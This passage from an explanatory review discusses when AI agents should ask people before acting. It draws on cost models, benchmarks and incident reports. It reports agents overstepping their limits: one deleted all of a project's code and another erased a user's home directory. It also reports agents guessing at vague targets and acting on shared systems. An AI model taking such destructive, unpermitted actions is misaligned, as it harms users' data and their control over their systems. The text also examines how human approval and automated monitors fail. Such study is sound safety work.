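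Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A method that trains confidence to match accuracy cut Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error from 73% to 2%, but raised d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41.

Researchers could detect the problem by choosing a topic the model usually declines, teaching it the answers to half of the questions, and showing it the other half equally often without answers. A model that had learned to decline the topic would still decline both halves, while one that relied on familiarity would start answering both. Only a model that based its decision on whether it had learned the answer would answer the first half and decline or look up the second.

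## When an agent working alone should ask a person

In the training studies, a bad decision about help led at worst to a wrong answer. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, can also delete files, spend money or send messages, and some of these actions can't be undone. The help may come from a person, who answers more slowly than a search engine and dislikes being interrupted, but can say what they want and what they will allow.

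The rule for seeking help accounts for both changes. An irreversible act raises L, the harm of a mistake, and asking a person usually raises c, the penalty for getting help. Suppose the person always answers correctly and c is 0.5. The agent should then ask when its chance of being right is below 87.5% if L = 3, or below 99.9% if L = 499.

### Facts, goals and permission

An agent may need to ask a person because it lacks a fact, such as whether a file has a backup. It may have the facts but not know the goal, because the request has several reasonable meanings. Or it may know what the user wants but not have permission to do it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a shared calendar, where an agent may be able to cancel somebody else's meeting without having the authority to do so.

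A sense of familiarity can help an agent notice that it lacks a fact, though it can mislead when an obscure question involves a famous name. It is little help in judging whether the agent understands the goal, since "clean up the project" is a very common request that means different things to different people. It is even less help in judging whether the agent has permission, because the number of delete commands in a model's training data has nothing to do with who owns a particular file. An agent that relied only on a perfect signal of what it knows would therefore still miss many occasions when it should ask.

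### Files that look temporary

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting a project's temporary files. The agent finds a folder called "tmp_export" that nobody has opened for eight months. Its name and age suggest that it is temporary, and deleting such folders is routine. Perhaps 99 in 100 are disposable, but this one holds the only copy of a colleague's survey data.

The agent can check for itself whether a backup exists and whether any programs still read the folder. Only the user can say whether "temporary" meant files with that label or files that nobody needs. The colleague may have to give permission for the deletion. A backup would make a mistake less harmful, but it wouldn't give the user the right to delete the data.

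At 99% confidence and L = 499, the agent should ask. If it can first copy the folder to another drive, L might fall to 3, and the agent could reasonably go ahead without asking whether anyone needs the data.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often agents cause such harm.

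*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar situations under controlled conditions, using 69 routine software tasks such as deleting a temporary tag or a stale branch. Each task had 32 wordings, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or damage a shared system. Five combinations of model and harness (the program that runs a model's tool calls) did the tasks with confirmation prompts switched off.

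Agents asked more often as the wording of the target became vaguer, but they still often guessed. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% with the most precise wording to 75.1% with the vaguest. Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0%), where a mistake could do more damage, as on contained tasks (65.5%). Under the cost rule, an agent with the same doubts should be much less willing to act when a mistake would do more harm.

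Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent a specific question to ask, while danger alone doesn't reveal a missing fact to ask about. An agent that finds two folders may ask which one to delete, but an agent that finds only "tmp_export" has no such question. The test included several small models, so stronger models may be more cautious, and it covered only two levels of damage.

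### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that already knows it is missing something, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. Each period, it can search old records for the date or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send a question to a person, who is available each period with probability a. While it waits, it can keep working or searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

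In this model, p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

This chance normally falls with each failure, because the records look less and less likely to contain the answer. An agent with no other work should therefore search until its failures reach a threshold and then ask. After asking, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

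q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, and w is the cost of each period of delay. The left side is the expected saving from one more search, since a success spares the person from answering and the agent from an average wait of 1/a periods.

In their numerical case, w = η = 1, c = 0.1, a = 0.5, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The first search has a 30% chance of success, which falls to 21% after one failure and about 2% after five. An agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. The point at which it should first ask depends on a separate fee for interrupting the person:

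| Fee for interrupting | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If the person were available in only one period in ten, then under the same formula the waiting agent would continue until seven searches had failed.

When an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask sooner, because the agent can work while it waits. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer under the best policy from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore not in itself a sign of good judgement.

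When several agents share one person, each question can delay the others. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, for a penalty of 2. Wang and colleagues built a policy that accounts for such delays in each pair of tasks. In simulations, its penalties were lower than those of a policy that ignored the delays, by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They also tested it with language models doing sets of four purchasing tasks. When searches carried a high penalty and the person was rarely available, the models asked 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0.

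The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent never acts on a guess. It applies only after the agent has noticed that something is missing, so it can't help an agent that sees nothing unusual about "tmp_export". When the agent needs permission that no record can supply, p is 0, so searching is pointless.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through a long task, while clarifying inputs remained useful until about halfway. Asking after the midpoint led to worse results than never asking. These results concern task success, but it is still worth asking permission just before an irreversible act, even if that slows the work.

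### How missed requests add up

If an agent has a 2% chance of failing to ask each time it should, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 such decisions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An agent that rarely does anything irreversible could take a long time to face 100 such decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls made through the company's public API appear irreversible. At that rate, 100 irreversible calls would come up in about 12,500 calls, and not all of those 100 would require a question.

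The 87% figure is correct only if the misses are independent, but they often share a cause. If an agent treats "tmp" in a name as proof that a folder is disposable, it may wrongly delete every important folder with such a name. In the extreme case, the average is still two misses, but there is a 2% chance that the agent misses all 100 requests and a 98% chance that it misses none.

A second opinion also helps less when the reviewer's mistakes have the same cause as the agent's. If the agent misses 2% of the time and the reviewer independently overlooks 2% of those misses, both fail on only 0.04% of decisions, and the chance of at least one undetected miss in 100 decisions falls from 87% to about 4%. If the reviewer relies on the same folder name as the agent, it approves everything the agent missed, and the chance stays at 87%.

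*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of errors with a shared cause. The study ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses, removing or blurring information about the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent could do. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished the work about as often, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished it and obeyed the restrictions. If each run had even a 1% independent chance of success, about 29 would have succeeded. Repeating the task or switching models didn't help, because every agent lacked the same information.

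The zero is partly due to the scoring, which penalised agents for breaking rules nobody had told them. But the agents also rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had received full instructions, success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the restrictions were missing. Agents seem much better at noticing that they don't know what to produce than that they may not be allowed to do something.

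### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's field data come from Claude Code, its tool for programming with an agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops on complex tasks outnumbered users' interruptions. Another model grouped the reasons for stopping:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
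|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Requesting missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before acting | 11% |

These figures show that the agent asks for all three kinds of help, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Complex tasks also take more steps, so even an agent that stopped at random would ask more often on them. The data omit the times the agent should have stopped but didn't, and Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary.

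Benchmarks can count missed questions because their designers know what information is missing. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated shopping, email and other apps. Each task required the agent to clarify a request, report that it was impossible, get confirmation, or do some combination of these. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 41.8% when the agent could ask questions, 78.1% when it received all the answers in advance, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to help. Most of the difficulty therefore came from getting and using the missing information. On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the questions they needed to.

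The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% with another. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for asking the right questions improved both its questions and its success on tasks, including in areas outside that training. But in one common failure it describes, the agent confidently believes something false and shows no sign of noticing a gap in what it knows, as in the "tmp_export" example.

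### Approval rules and outside checks

A fixed rule can require approval for certain acts no matter how confident the agent is. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can read files and edit the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to write elsewhere in the home directory or to submit a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The user has to choose a fully automatic mode to remove these checks.

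Rules based on location could still miss "tmp_export" because it is inside the project. A rule that requires approval for every permanent deletion would catch it, but would also interrupt the user for the 99 harmless folders, and the prompt for the dangerous folder would look just like the others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people readily accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. With an approval rule, the person can therefore make the same mistake as the agent and treat a dangerous deletion as safe because it looks familiar.

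In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven actions, and 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Another group, who wrote rules in advance, chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The results probably overstate carelessness, because some participants may have wanted the extra actions, such as buying travel insurance for $12, and nobody had real files or money at risk.

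Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A more informative test used planted dangerous commands. The software vendor Hyrax reports that Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic reviewer caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the reviewer, and planted commands may differ from real mistakes, but the gap between the testers and the reviewer is very large.

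In the earlier example, if an agent misses 2% of needed requests and a person catches 13.6% of those misses, the chance of at least one undetected miss in 100 needed requests falls only from 87% to about 83%. With the automatic reviewer, it falls to about 20%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but an automatic reviewer that is itself a language model may be misled by the same cue as the agent.

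People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections probably reflect changed preferences rather than errors. A plan also can't reveal a hazard the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the contents of "tmp_export".

Approval also takes time. Participants in Yan's experiment spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. Zhong and colleagues describe sessions with hundreds of prompts. At eight seconds each, 300 prompts would take 40 minutes, and longer if the user was away when some appeared. Zhong and colleagues also found that such prompts lead some users to approve everything automatically, which removes the protection.

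An alternative is to make mistakes reversible. The file system YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and interrupts the work only to ask about sensitive access. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system and needed less input from users. This protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising a hazard, but it can't recall a sent email or a leaked password. Users may also accept the final list of changes without reading it, and a deletion awaiting approval doesn't free disk space.
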